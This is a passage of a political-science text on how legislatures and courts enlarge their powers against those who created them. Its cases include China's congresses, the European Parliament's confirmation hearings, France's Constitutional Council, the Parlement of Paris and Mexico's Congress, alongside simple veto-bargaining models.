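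The deputies' resistance to Gorbachev's nominees was uneven. In January 1991 they confirmed a new prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, by 279 votes to 75 after little discussion, as Deseret News' *Gorbachev Nominee Wins Swift Approval* reports. By then Gorbachev had moved the cabinet from parliament's authority to his own. Yet in March the deputies twice rejected his chief of staff for a seat on a new national security council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Security Council Nominees Spark Battle* (1991). The nominee was one of Gorbachev's closest aides, so the rejection was plainly a defeat for Gorbachev himself.

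### China's local congresses after 1995

China has people's congresses at every level from the township to the nation. Voters elect the township and county congresses, and each congress then elects the one above it. Delegates also elect the heads of their local government. The local Party committee nominates candidates for these posts, and for decades the delegates simply approved them.

Delegates can nominate their own candidates for these posts if enough of them sign, ten in a county or township, so a Party committee's candidate may face a rival the committee did not choose. In 1995 China's leaders reformed both the law and the Party's regulations on selecting officials. Manion (2008) studied the results in *When Communist Party Candidates Can Lose, Who Wins?*, using official documents, Chinese-language publications, interviews, her own observation and election results. In the first elections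 after the reforms, more than 17,000 Communist Party candidates lost.

The number of defeats is less dramatic given the size of the system. In 2009 the election specialist Yawei Liu put the number of counties at 2,860 and of townships at 41,000, in testimony for the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *What Democracy Means in China After 30 Years of Reform*. If there were about as many in the late 1990s, there were about four defeats for every ten congresses, and each congress fills several posts, so most of the Party's candidates must have won. Many of those who defeated the rest were probably Party members too, since the Party holds about 65% of seats in township congresses and 70% or more above that level.

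But the delegates' votes did matter. Officials broke rules to win them, which they would have had no reason to do if approval were certain. Cheng Li, a specialist on China's leaders, told the same commission about an assistant governor of Hebei province who bribed provincial delegates in 2007 to become vice governor. A vice governor in Shaanxi had friends call and text 50 officials to ask for their votes, which Party rules also forbade. Over two years the Party's personnel department found 121 similar cases of lobbying and other wrongdoing.

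Manion concludes that both the congresses and the Party gained. In her testimony to the commission, she described the reforms as a risky strategy by leaders in Beijing, who accepted particular losses to make one-party rule last longer. A local committee can now lose if it ignores local interests when it picks candidates, so it has reason to choose people the community will accept. Delegates also bring local knowledge. Manion's *Information for Autocrats* (2015), based on surveys of 5,130 delegates and constituents, found that candidates nominated by ordinary voters tended to have qualities that marked them as reliable representatives of their community, while those nominated by the Party tended to have the competence and loyalty that officials value. Delegates of both kinds mostly saw their job as pressing local government for public services, and no longer thought of themselves as agents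 of the state.

Whether these congresses were independent depends on who counts as the founder. They were independent of the local committee, since delegates rejected its candidate for someone else and the result held. But the leaders in Beijing had written the rules that made such defeats possible, and they did not particularly care who became township head. The defeats were useful to them as long as delegates chose among acceptable people and did not challenge the Party's monopoly. Soviet deputies went beyond any such limit after their first refusals and took up the rules that decided who could serve alongside them.

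The Party has used a similar method inside its own Central Committee, the council that formally elects its top leaders. Li reports in *From Selection to Election?* that delegates to the 2007 Party congress had 221 candidates for 204 full seats. A preliminary ballot showed the leaders which of their favourites were at risk of losing and gave them time to lobby before the real vote. Some results were still surprising. Deng Liqun, a hardliner who had sat on the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, failed to win re-election to the committee in 1987. In 1997 Xi Jinping, the son of a vice-premier, won fewer votes than any of the other 150 alternate, or non-voting, members elected, but he still became leader of the Party in 2012.

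### Contested selection in China since

In 2008 it looked as if contested elections might spread to higher offices. The city of Shenzhen published draft guidelines that would have let delegates choose district and bureau heads from several candidates after public debates, and choose the mayor the same way within three years. But Li already doubted that the Party would give up control of major appointments, and an official adviser who had helped draft the guidelines described elections as only a supplement to selection from above.

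Most of the later evidence concerns the earlier stage, in which voters choose the delegates. Any ten voters may nominate someone, but local election committees decide which names reach the final ballot. In the 2011 and 2012 elections, officials discouraged and blocked people who tried to stand without the Party's backing, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Officials Discourage and Prevent Independent Candidates*. Before Beijing's local elections in November 2021, police kept constant watch on about ten activists who had announced their candidacies and escorted some out of town until voting ended. In Hubei province, would-be candidates could not get the form for collecting endorsements, Radio Free Asia's *Independent election hopeful taken away by police in China's Chongqing* reports.

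These cases show that the Party closely controls who enters the congresses, which makes it safer to let delegates occasionally reject a nominee. They leave unclear how often delegates still defeat the Party's nominees for local office. There is little sign of refusal at the national level, where the votes of March 2026 were nearly unanimous.

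## Turning a right to be consulted into a veto

The Soviet and Chinese legislators who rejected nominees used a power they already had on paper. An oversight body can also enlarge a narrow mandate by writing its own procedures and interpreting its own powers until others accept the result as law. The governments that set up the European Parliament in the 1950s only had to consult it. Its members now pass most EU laws jointly with the member governments and can stop a new European Commission from taking office. France's Constitutional Council enlarged its mandate much faster, in a single decision in 1971.

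### The isoglucose judgment

Under the 1957 treaty that created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, national ministers meeting as the Council made the laws. Twenty-two articles required them to ask for the European Parliament's opinion first, but they did not have to follow it. *The European Parliament as a Driving Force of Constitutionalisation* (Héritier, Moury and colleagues, 2015) quotes an official who remembered the Council treating Parliament with "complete disdain and disregard". Parliament's members came from national parliaments until 1979, when voters elected them directly for the first time. The new members demanded a larger role in lawmaking, but the Council promised only to keep them informed.

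The treaty set no deadline for Parliament's opinion. In June 1979 the Council adopted a regulation without one, limiting the production of isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. Two producers asked the European Court of Justice to annul the regulation, and Parliament joined the case on their side. (Héritier and colleagues describe the case as Parliament's own appeal.) The Court annulled the regulation in October 1980. The judges reasoned that the Council could not skip consultation because it lets the people take part in the exercise of power through a representative assembly.

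Under the judgment, a law had to wait if Parliament gave no opinion. The opinion itself was still not binding. The Council could adopt a law the day after receiving an unfavourable opinion, so members of Parliament gained more by withholding an opinion than by objecting. In 1981 they rewrote their rules of procedure to take advantage of this. They would vote on their amendments to a proposal first, and could then delay the final vote on the opinion until the Commission, which drafts EU laws, said whether it accepted the amendments.

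Suppose each month of delay costs the governments *m*, they expect to wait *t* months, and the amendment that Parliament wants would cost them *k*. They do better to accept it when

k < m·t

If m is 4 and t is 3, they should accept any amendment that leaves them worse off by less than 12. If hardly anyone is waiting for the law and m is only 0.1, the limit falls to 0.3, and Parliament can expect to gain almost nothing.

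This let Parliament delay legislation but not yet veto it. The judges had pointed out that the Council had not asked Parliament for an urgent debate or an extra session, though it could have. In 1995 the Court ruled against Parliament in a similar case about tariff preferences, because the Council had asked for an urgent opinion and members had ended their session without giving one. The isoglucose producers gained little from their victory, since the Council obtained Parliament's opinion and reimposed the limits retroactively in 1981.

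### From an unrequested vote to a binding one

Parliament had even less say over who sat in the Commission, because governments alone chose the commissioners. Parliament could, however, dismiss the whole executive by a two-thirds majority, a right that Del Monte, in *The European Parliament's powers*, traces to a 1951 treaty.

In February 1981 the European Parliament debated the incoming Commission, led by Gaston Thorn, and held a vote of confidence in it. The treaties neither provided for such a vote nor forbade it, and a defeat would have had no legal effect. Neither the Council nor the Commission could stop members from voting on whatever they liked.

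The governments and the Commission then began to treat the vote as part of the procedure. At Stuttgart in June 1983, the heads of government declared that each new Commission would present its programme to Parliament for a debate and a vote. In January 1985 the commissioners under Jacques Delors put off taking their oath until Parliament had voted its confidence in them, though nobody could have made them wait. Héritier and colleagues think that the Commission wanted an elected assembly's approval because the legitimacy would strengthen it in dealings with the governments.

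The Maastricht Treaty, agreed in 1991, made the vote binding, so a Commission could not take office without Parliament's approval. Britain and Denmark resisted at first. Richard Corbett, whom Héritier and colleagues cite, observed that even governments that did not want to strengthen Parliament accepted the change because it seemed to do little more than confirm existing practice. The same governments had stopped short of a vote of confidence at Stuttgart eight years earlier, when the practice was new.

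Parliament gained more power over the choice of Commission president than governments had intended. At Maastricht the governments refused to let Parliament elect the president and agreed only to consult it on their candidate. One government said it could accept consultation because it would not give Parliament a veto. Parliament then wrote into its own rules that the governments would have to find someone else if it voted against their candidate. In 1994, before voting on Jacques Santer, it threatened to use its binding vote on the whole Commission to reject all its members if the governments presented him again after a defeat. Santer agreed that a defeat would mean a new candidate, and he won by only 260 votes to 238. Parliament had turned its right to be consulted into a veto. Héritier and colleagues found no sign that the governments had noticed this possibility when they negotiated the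 two rights. The next treaty, signed at Amsterdam in 1997, gave Parliament the right to approve the president.

A practice can also lapse before it becomes law. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, requires the heads of government to take account of the European elections when they propose a Commission president. Most of Parliament's party groups took this to mean that the president should be one of the lead candidates the parties named before the election. On that basis, they secured Jean-Claude Juncker's nomination in 2014, over the objections of Britain and Hungary. In 2019 the heads of government proposed Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a lead candidate, and Parliament elected her anyway by 383 votes to 327.

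### Threatening to reject everyone

The Maastricht Treaty let Parliament accept or reject the Commission only as a whole. Members wanted to judge the nominees one by one, so they gave themselves the right to hold hearings. Russack (2024), in *Confirmation Hearings and Voting in the New Commission*, notes that both Delors and Santer were sceptical, because commissioners are supposed to be collectively responsible. Parliament replied that it would not schedule the vote on the new Commission until the nominees had appeared. Its president, Klaus Hänsch, offered a compromise in which committees would only record their impressions of the nominees, without voting on them. The first hearings took place in the winter of 1994–95, though the treaties still do not mention hearings.

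A committee's verdict has no legal force, so its effect depends on the threat to reject everybody. Suppose that replacing one nominee costs the Commission president *r*, that losing the vote on the whole Commission would cost *D*, and that the president thinks members will carry out their threat with probability *q*. It is better to replace the nominee when

q·D > r

which is the same as q > r/D. If D is ten times r, a threat with only an 11% chance of being real is enough. A power that looks too drastic to use is therefore worth a good deal in bargaining. Members also have less to lose than the governments do if a new Commission fails, which makes the threat easier to believe.

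In the first two rounds of hearings, members of Parliament won only changes to nominees' responsibilities. Meanwhile, their power over sitting commissioners grew. In March 1999 Jacques Santer and his entire Commission resigned over mismanagement, fearing that Parliament would dismiss them. Santer's successor, Romano Prodi, promised to consider asking any commissioner to resign if Parliament lost confidence in that person.

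The real test of the hearings came in 2004, when a committee narrowly opposed Rocco Buttiglione, Italy's nominee for justice commissioner, over his views on homosexuality and the role of women. The incoming president, José Manuel Barroso, at first refused to change his team, but gave way when it became likely that Parliament would reject the whole team. Italy and Latvia sent new nominees, and Hungary's nominee took a different post.

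| Round | Nominee and country | Main objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Rocco Buttiglione, Italy | Views on homosexuality and the role of women | Franco Frattini |
| 2004 | Ingrida Udre, Latvia | Suspected conflict of interest over financial irregularities | Andris Piebalgs |
| 2009 (hearings in early 2010) | Rumiana Jeleva, Bulgaria | Suspected conflict of interest; poor knowledge of her field | Kristalina Georgieva |
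| 2014 | Alenka Bratušek, Slovenia | Lack of experience; poor hearing | Violeta Bulc |
| 2019 | László Trócsányi, Hungary | Suspected conflict of interest | Olivér Várhelyi |
| 2019 | Rovana Plumb, Romania | Suspected conflict of interest | Adina Vălean |
| 2019 | Sylvie Goulard, France | Suspected conflict of interest | Thierry Breton |

The seven in the table, which follows Russack's list, make up about one in fifteen of the roughly 100 original nominees, compared with about one in six for the Soviet ministers of 1989. The count leaves out anyone a government decided not to nominate for fear of the hearings, so it may understate Parliament's influence. But each government chose the replacement itself. Hungary replaced Trócsányi with Várhelyi, who is also close to Viktor Orbán, its prime minister at the time.

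The procedure has become more elaborate since 1995. Parliament's legal affairs committee first checks each nominee's financial interests, though it cannot investigate and relies on what the nominee declares. The nominee then answers written questions and faces a three-hour public hearing. Afterwards the party groups' representatives on the committee try to agree on a verdict. If those in favour fall short of two-thirds, the nominee may have to answer more questions or attend a second hearing, and the full committee can finally decide by majority vote. A rejection only opens a negotiation between the presidents of Parliament and the Commission.

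### Why every nominee passed in 2024

Every nominee passed in 2024, for the first time in 20 years. According to CEPS's *All chill, no grill* (2024), the big party groups had agreed on this outcome before the hearings began.

Each of these groups had its own nominees to protect. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest, had 14. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats cared most about Teresa Ribera of Spain, and the EPP, with support from the far right, scheduled her hearing last. Russack reports a widespread view that this made her a hostage, since Socialists who rejected an EPP nominee could expect the EPP to retaliate against her. Groups without nominees, such as the Greens and the Left, were freer to criticise but had too few votes. In the inequality above, q was close to zero because the members who would have had to carry out the threat stood to lose from it.

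The agreement broke down in the second week. The EPP's Spanish members blamed Ribera for the handling of deadly floods in Valencia, and the Socialists objected to a vice-presidency for Raffaele Fitto, an Italian from a party to the right of the EPP. On November 12 the committees postponed their verdicts on all six vice-presidential nominees and on Várhelyi, whom Hungary had nominated again. The groups then made a package deal in which the Socialists accepted Fitto and the EPP accepted Ribera. Várhelyi, until then the enlargement commissioner, won approval for the health post but lost some of the duties planned for him, as ABC News' *EU lawmakers seal a deal* reports.

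In the opinion column *European Parliament's first rule*, Robustelli (2024) argued that national leaders had told members to stop and that the members had obeyed. Robustelli names several leaders but gives no evidence of what they said. The bargain between the groups is enough to explain the outcome, whether or not leaders intervened.

Party bargaining predates 2024, and it can also bring nominees down. In 2019 the legal affairs committee had already rejected one nominee from the EPP and one from the Socialists when Goulard, a liberal, came up for her hearing. Some commentators thought that the two larger groups rejected her in retaliation, though she also faced questions about her integrity. So a rejection is not always the result of careful scrutiny. In 2024 Parliament had the same formal power, but the main groups preferred to bargain with it, and approval did not mean that members had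 found every nominee suitable. Parliament approved the new Commission by 370 votes to 282, a much narrower margin than the 461 to 157 of 2019.

### The 2026 agreement with the Commission

While the parties were trading nominees, Parliament was renegotiating its working rules with the Commission. Members approved a revised framework agreement on March 11, 2026, by 446 votes to 100 with 72 abstentions, and the two presidents signed it on April 28. It requires an incoming Commission president to tell Parliament the team's planned structure before the hearings start. It also commits the Commission to treating Parliament and the Council equally, for example in access to meetings and information.

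The agreement still includes Prodi's promise of 1999. If Parliament withdraws its confidence in a commissioner, the president must either require that person's resignation or explain the refusal to members. Under the previous agreement, from 2010, the president had to "seriously consider" such a request, and the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026) shows that the new text has only "consider". The duty to act or explain matters more than the missing adverb, but Parliament still cannot dismiss an individual commissioner, a right it has requested several times.

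The agreement also covers Article 122 of the EU's main treaty, which lets the Council adopt emergency measures without Parliament's approval. The Commission must now justify each use of the article to members in detail. Parliament had already asked the Court of Justice in August 2025 to annul one such measure, a defence loan programme called SAFE, according to the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025).

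The governments are not party to the agreement, and they objected strongly. In a letter drafted in February 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) denied that any general principle of equal treatment exists and reserved the right to go to court. The agreement states that it does not affect any institution's powers. The governments have reason to be wary of that assurance. They were also told at Maastricht that a vote on the Commission merely confirmed existing practice, and within three years Parliament was using that vote to claim a veto over the president.

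### Strategies for gaining further rights

Meissner and Schoeller (2019), in *Rising despite the polycrisis?*, studied how Parliament obtained rights that the Lisbon Treaty had not given it. They conducted 14 interviews, mostly with EU officials, and compared successes and failures in two fields, the management of the eurozone crisis and trade agreements. They identify the following strategies, the first two of which they group together as obstruction:

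- *Delaying* means withholding a decision that others need. Members stalled two laws on supervising eurozone budgets, known as the Two-Pack, until they won the right to question more officials and receive regular reports. One Parliament official recalled sitting through several negotiations in which nothing moved.
- *Sanctioning* means blocking a decision now to get better treatment next time. In February 2010 members rejected an agreement that gave the United States data on European bank transfers, after the Commission and the Council had ignored their requests for information. Both then promised to keep them fully informed about its replacement.
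- *Linking issues* means making support for one thing depend on another. Parliament had an equal say with the Council on only four of the six laws in a package on economic policy, the Six-Pack. It threatened to block those four and so gained an equal say on the other two in practice. One interviewee called this "a little friendly blackmail".
- *Allying* means finding a government that will make Parliament's case. The Fiscal Compact, a treaty on budget discipline, needed nearly every government's agreement, so even one ally could be enough. Parliament used such support to obtain a report after each summit of eurozone leaders.
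- *Moving first* means starting a practice that others would find costly to stop, as with the vote of 1981. During trade talks with the United States that began in 2013, members met American officials themselves, although negotiating was the Commission's job.
- *Mobilising the public* makes refusal costly for governments that face voters. In the same talks, members worked with campaign groups and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. By 2015 every member could consult the confidential negotiating texts.

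The failures help show when these strategies work. In 2011 the governments needed Parliament's consent to a treaty change before they could set up the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund for eurozone countries. Members asked for a part in negotiating the fund, and the governments ignored them. Meissner and Schoeller argue that governments give way when they would rather include Parliament than lose the agreement it can block. Governments did so over the Fiscal Compact, which set rules for budgets, but the fund committed large sums of taxpayers' money, and they did not want to share control over that.

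The condition k < m·t implies that urgency also matters. When governments wanted the European Central Bank to start supervising banks, they feared that a banking crisis could break up the eurozone. Parliament held up the law until the bank agreed to share records of its supervisors' meetings and let Parliament vote on the supervisors' chair. Parliament also held out over who would choose the indicators for detecting economic imbalances, but gained only a promise that the Commission would consult it and explain its choices. The main law could pass without the indicators, and delay did governments little harm.

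Mobilising the public failed when the other side had more resources. Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups demanded the documents from negotiations on ACTA, an anti-counterfeiting agreement, but well-funded business groups supported the agreement and the Commission kept most of the documents secret. Parliament then rejected ACTA in 2012, and the Commission was much more open in the talks with the United States that followed.

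These cases are good evidence that the strategies can work, but not of how often they do, since Meissner and Schoeller chose the cases for their outcomes. A new right may also change little. Meissner and Schoeller cite other research that found Parliament had only limited influence on economic policy during the crisis, despite its new rights. Delay still affects major decisions. Members repeatedly resisted attempts to rush through a trade deal with the United States, which took nearly a year to ratify. Analysts quoted by Di Sario (2026), in *A year on, the EU has a trade deal with the U.S*, thought the wait had helped Europe.

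### Whether governments gave the powers away

Governments may have strengthened Parliament because they believed that European lawmaking needed more democracy. If so, Parliament's tactics mattered much less. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Every treaty change required every government's agreement, and Parliament could not force any of them to sign. The Council began consulting Parliament more widely than the treaty required as early as 1960, long before members learned to use delay. Germany and Italy repeatedly argued for a stronger Parliament. Some governments would transfer new powers to the European level only if Parliament gained power too.

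But a general belief in democracy does not explain why Parliament gained some powers and not others. The governments at Maastricht explicitly declined to give it a veto over the Commission president, and its members created one within three years. No government ever proposed putting the hearings into a treaty. Parliament remains weakest on the EU's revenue, where the governments have the most to lose, although the democratic argument for involving it is at least as strong there.

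Héritier and colleagues accept both explanations. Parliament commissioned their study, which might have encouraged them to credit its skill, but the sequence of events supports their conclusion. Members usually established a practice first, and governments that wanted a stronger Parliament then persuaded other governments to accept it in a treaty. The belief in democracy gave members allies and made it embarrassing to take a practice away from them. The members' tactics largely determined which practices a treaty could recognise.

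### France's Constitutional Council

The founders of France's Fifth Republic created the Constitutional Council in 1958 to keep parliament within its new limits. The constitution listed the subjects on which parliament could legislate and left the rest to the government, and the Council was to enforce that division. Michel Debré, who led the drafting, called it a weapon against the deviation of the parliamentary system. The Council had no elected members and could not bargain over laws. Only the president, the prime minister and the presidents of the two chambers of parliament could send it an ordinary law before the law took effect.

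For its first decade the Council mostly behaved as its founders expected. In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle held a referendum on electing the president directly, bypassing the parliamentary procedure for amending the constitution. The president of the Senate asked the Council to strike down the result, and its members answered that they had no power to review a law that the people had adopted.

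The case that changed the Council's role began in 1970, when the government banned a Maoist group. Simone de Beauvoir and others founded an association to support the group's newspaper, and the Paris police, on the interior minister's instructions, refused to register it. An administrative court ruled the refusal illegal because a 1901 law required officials to register any association that filed the right papers. The government then proposed a bill that would let officials delay registration while a court decided whether the association was lawful. The National Assembly passed it over the Senate's opposition, and the Senate's president, Alain Poher, sent it to the Council.

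Nothing in the main articles of the constitution protected freedom of association, so the members turned to its preamble. The preamble affirmed France's attachment to the rights set out in the Declaration of 1789 and in the preamble to the 1946 constitution. The 1946 preamble endorsed the "fundamental principles recognised by the laws of the Republic". The members decided that freedom of association, as established by the law of 1901, was one of those principles, and that parliament could not override it. On July 16, 1971, they struck down the central part of the bill.

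The drafters had not intended this. When they discussed the text in 1958, the government's representative, Raymond Janot, told them that the preamble would not have constitutional force. By treating the preamble as binding, the members gave themselves a catalogue of rights to judge laws against. The government accepted the decision and published the law without the offending part.

The politicians who had appointed the nine members had little power over them, because each member served for nine years and could not be reappointed. De Gaulle had left office in 1969, which may have made defiance easier. The government also had no simple way to reverse the decision. The ordinary procedure for amending the constitution required the agreement of the Senate, which had opposed the bill.

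At first, hardly anyone could ask the Council to use its new power, and it had reviewed fewer than ten ordinary laws by 1974. That October, under President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, parliament amended the constitution so that any 60 deputies or 60 senators could refer a law to the Council. Giscard presented this as a liberal reform, but he had won the presidency that May with less than 51% of the vote, so his supporters also had reason to want protection in case they lost next time. Most of the left voted against the change, but both left and right used it when in opposition. After the left won power in 1981, the right referred the new government's law nationalising banks and large companies, and the Council made the government pay shareholders more. Since 2010, parties to court cases have also been able to challenge laws already in force.

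### How the two routes differ

The European Parliament gained power in small steps, and others had to accept each one. The Constitutional Council changed its role in a single decision because its job was to interpret the constitution, whereas Parliament had to rely on the Court of Justice to decide what consultation meant.

An EU law that required consultation could not go ahead until Parliament had given its opinion, so members could bargain over every such law. A French law, by contrast, went ahead unless someone referred it to the Constitutional Council. The Council's members could not choose their cases, and they were able to rule on the 1971 bill only because Poher referred it. The 1974 reform therefore did as much for their power as the 1971 decision, because it gave the right of referral to opponents of the government of the day, who had the strongest reason to use it.

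In both cases the founders had written rules that they could not easily change. Reversing Parliament's interpretation of a treaty required the agreement of every member government, including those that liked the result. Reversing the French decision required the agreement of the Senate, which had been on the other side of the dispute. Such rules usually protect a founder's arrangements from later opponents, but here they made it hard for the founders to undo the body's new reading of its powers. A founder who can change the rules alone can reverse such a reading immediately.

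## Blocking laws, and changing them without a vote against

The European Parliament spent decades winning the right to block a law. Many other legislatures have formally had that right from the start. The number of bills they reject is an incomplete measure of whether they use it, because it leaves out every bill that a founder softened to avoid defeat.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote in which one side completely controls the proposal. They had in mind American school districts, where officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The same reasoning applies to a founder and an oversight body.

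Possible policies can be placed on a line where the present policy is 0, the founder wants 10, and the body's median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 3. Members prefer whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. If the body cannot refuse a proposal, the founder sets the policy at 10. If it can, the founder proposes 6, the highest policy that the median member finds at least as good as the present one, because 0 and 6 are both 3 steps from the member's ideal. The bill then passes.

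The veto has moved the policy from 10 to 6, but the founder's bills still pass every time, as they did when the body was powerless. A count of rejected bills would therefore show none of the veto's effect.

The members still do not get what they want. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that a proposal at twice the member's ideal leaves that member no better off than the existing policy. To reach 3, members need the right to amend the proposal or make their own.

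The result also depends on the default rule. If a refusal leaves the policy at *q*, and q is below 3, the median member accepts anything up to

6 − q

When q is 2, the founder can get only 4. When q is −4, which might represent schools closing or a government running out of money, the founder gets the full 10 and the veto has no effect. For this reason, Romer and Rosenthal suspected that a plan to make American federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years could strengthen the agencies. Congress would find it hard to refuse a large budget if the alternative was no budget.

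Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes that the founder knows what the members want and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and its prediction changes if either assumption fails.

Suppose the founder thinks that the median member wants 3 with probability *p*, and otherwise wants only 1. A proposal of 2 is sure to pass, while a proposal of 6 passes with probability *p*. If the founder values every step towards 10 equally, proposing 6 is better when 6*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/3. The founder may therefore accept an almost two-in-three chance of defeat. A rejection then partly reflects the founder's wrong guess, and a body can look more defiant simply because its preferences have become harder to predict. The founder could instead offer several versions and let the members choose. *Delegation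 in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that this can be the founder's best course, and that the body then often gets exactly what it wants.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) models a proposer who learns from each rejection and may then make a different offer. When the founder can make a second offer, members who would have accepted 6 have a reason to refuse it, because the founder may mistake them for members who want less.

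Repeated proposals can also favour the founder. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that someone who can make one proposal after another, each against whatever passed before, can end up with her favourite policy from any starting point. This requires a choice with many dimensions, such as how to divide money among districts, so that there is always another majority to win over. The result fails when the policies lie on a single line, because no majority wants to move once the policy is at 3.

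*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) adds to the model the possibility that members cannot judge what a proposal would do. A veto is much less useful to them if they cannot tell whether a proposal is a 6 or a 10.

### The Parlement of Paris

The Parlement of Paris was a royal court of law that heard appeals from a large part of the kingdom. The French kings had never meant to give it a veto, but by custom a royal edict did not apply in that area until the judges had entered it in their registers. They could first send the king written objections, called *remonstrances*. If the king was unmoved, he could order them to register the edict, and as a last resort he could come to the court in person for a ceremony called a *lit de justice*. Because the judges acted in his name, their authority lapsed in his presence, and the clerk registered the edict even if they objected.

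The king could not easily replace the judges, because most of them had bought their posts and could sell them or leave them to their heirs. Louis XIV changed the procedure instead. From 1673 the judges had to register edicts first and object afterwards, and soon they rarely objected. When Louis died in 1715, his will limited the powers of the regent, Philippe d'Orléans. Philippe wanted the judges to set those limits aside. They did, and he restored their right to object before registering edicts.

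The judges often objected to the taxes raised to pay for the eighteenth century's wars. In 1763 Louis XV forced the registration of new taxes, but judges in Paris and in the provincial parlements kept resisting. Within months he gave up much of the plan and put one of the Paris judges in charge of finance.

The *lit de justice* adds a step to the model, since the founder can now override a refusal at some cost *f*. Overriding brings the policy to 10, while bargaining brings it to 6, so the king should override when

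f < 10 − 6 = 4

The ceremony itself took very little effort. The judges raised f by refusing to hear cases, which closed the courts, and by letting their remonstrances circulate in print. Lenders were also warier of royal loans that the judges had opposed.

The conflict reached a crisis in 1770, when the king stopped the judges' trial of the duc d'Aiguillon, his former commander in Brittany. The judges protested, and the chancellor, René de Maupeou, drew up an edict forbidding them to stop work or to act together with the provincial parlements. The king forced its registration in December, and the judges stopped work. On the night of January 19, 1771, musketeers went to their homes and demanded a written yes or no on whether they would return to duty. Most said no. Some who had said yes when alone took it back after meeting their colleagues the next day, which is broadly consistent with Granovetter's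 thresholds.

The government exiled the judges, confiscated their posts and created a new court of salaried judges whom the king appointed. The new judges gave him little trouble. The old court might never have returned if Louis XV had not died in May 1774. His grandson Louis XVI wanted to be popular and recalled the old judges that November.

In 1787 the parlements refused to accept a new land tax and a stamp duty, declaring that only the Estates-General, an assembly that had last met in 1614–15, could consent to such taxes. Louis XVI exiled them, recalled them, and in May 1788 tried to give the power of registration to a different court. By then the government was close to bankruptcy and could not sustain a long fight, so he gave in and called the Estates-General. The revolution that followed abolished the parlements in 1790.

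The judges' formal power changed little between 1771 and 1788. The king won the first fight and lost the second mainly because he needed money much more urgently by then.

### Mexico after 1997

Mexico's presidents had no equivalent of the *lit de justice*. They could not make new laws by decree, or even require Congress to treat a bill as urgent. They relied on the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which held an average of about 90% of lower-house seats from 1946 to 1985. Legislators could not stand for immediate re-election, so they looked to the party for their next job. No presidential bill lost a floor vote between 1940 and 1970, according to *Representation and Decision Making in the Mexican Congress* (Casar 2011). Presidents still had to negotiate with interest groups and PRI factions, but they did so outside Congress.

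Electoral reforms gradually made elections fairer. In July 1997 the PRI won only 239 of the 500 seats in the lower house (Political Database of the Americas, *1997 Legislative Elections*), where it had held a majority since its foundation in 1929 (Inter-Parliamentary Union, *Elections Held in 1997*). It kept the Senate and the presidency, but the president had lost control over who sat in Congress. Voters had replaced many loyal members, so Congress could become independent even if the loyal members never changed their minds.

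Casar's figures show what happened to presidential bills in the next four legislatures. The last column gives the president's successful bills as a share of all bills the lower house approved.

| Legislature | Introduced by the president | Approved | Left pending | Rejected | President's share of all approved bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 32 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 13% |
| 2000–2003 | 60 | 47 | 12 | 1 | 17% |
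| 2003–2006 | 44 | 23 | 19 | 2 | 5% |
| 2006–2009 | 37 | 32 | 5 | 0 | 6% |

Deputies rejected only 4 of 173 presidential bills in twelve years, but they left another 42 pending, which also kept those bills from becoming law. Presidents won approval for 97% of their bills between 1982 and 1988, but for an average of 73.5% after 1997.

An even larger change took place before bills reached Congress. In 1982–85 the president introduced 139 bills, or 45% of the total, and in 2006–09 only 37, or 1%. The share exaggerates the president's decline because deputies had begun to introduce thousands of bills, most of which failed, but the number of presidential bills also fell by almost three-quarters. Casar attributes part of this drop to presidents holding back bills they expected to lose, such as Vicente Fox's political reform and Felipe Calderón's telecommunications reform. The agenda-setter model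 predicts such caution. This caution also makes the 86% success rate of 2006–09 hard to interpret, because Calderón may have had a friendlier Congress or may have learned what would pass.

Congress was not responsible for every missing reform. Casar points out that the PRI also failed to pass tax, education and energy reforms when it had enough votes to pass them alone. All three large parties supported 55% of the presidential bills that came to a vote. Nacif (2006) similarly argues that Congress became an autonomous centre of decision while the president kept significant influence on policy.

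Calderón's party wanted to strengthen the president by changing the default rule so that his own budget would take effect whenever Congress failed to agree on one. That would put q at 10 on the line above, and the president could get everything he wanted by waiting. The opposition parties resisted proposals to strengthen the presidency.

Mexico's Congress was independent only while voters kept electing a divided legislature. Under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, legislators once approved more than 20 of his laws in less than 25 minutes, according to The Loop's *Why the Mexican Congress is too weak to control the President*. The governing coalition later grew large enough to amend the constitution by itself. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* observes that this took the veto away from the opposition and gave one to President Claudia Sheinbaum's smaller allies, whose votes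 she needs for a two-thirds majority. Her electoral reform failed in the lower house, as Mexico News Daily's *Time for plan B* reports, and she announced a new proposal. Given the coalition's size, some of its own members almost certainly withheld their votes.

### Vietnam's high-speed railway

In 2010 Vietnam's government asked the National Assembly to approve a 1,570-kilometre railway between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. It would cost $56 billion, close to 60% of the country's annual output, and the law required the assembly's approval for a project of that size. The government had good reason to expect approval. *Countries at the Crossroads 2010* (2010) counts 450 Communist Party members among the assembly's 493 elected deputies. The state railway company had also taken some deputies abroad to see fast trains. All the deputies who went on these trips supported the plan, as did those from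 provinces along the route, according to VietNamNet Bridge's *NA deputies debate North-South express railway* (2010).

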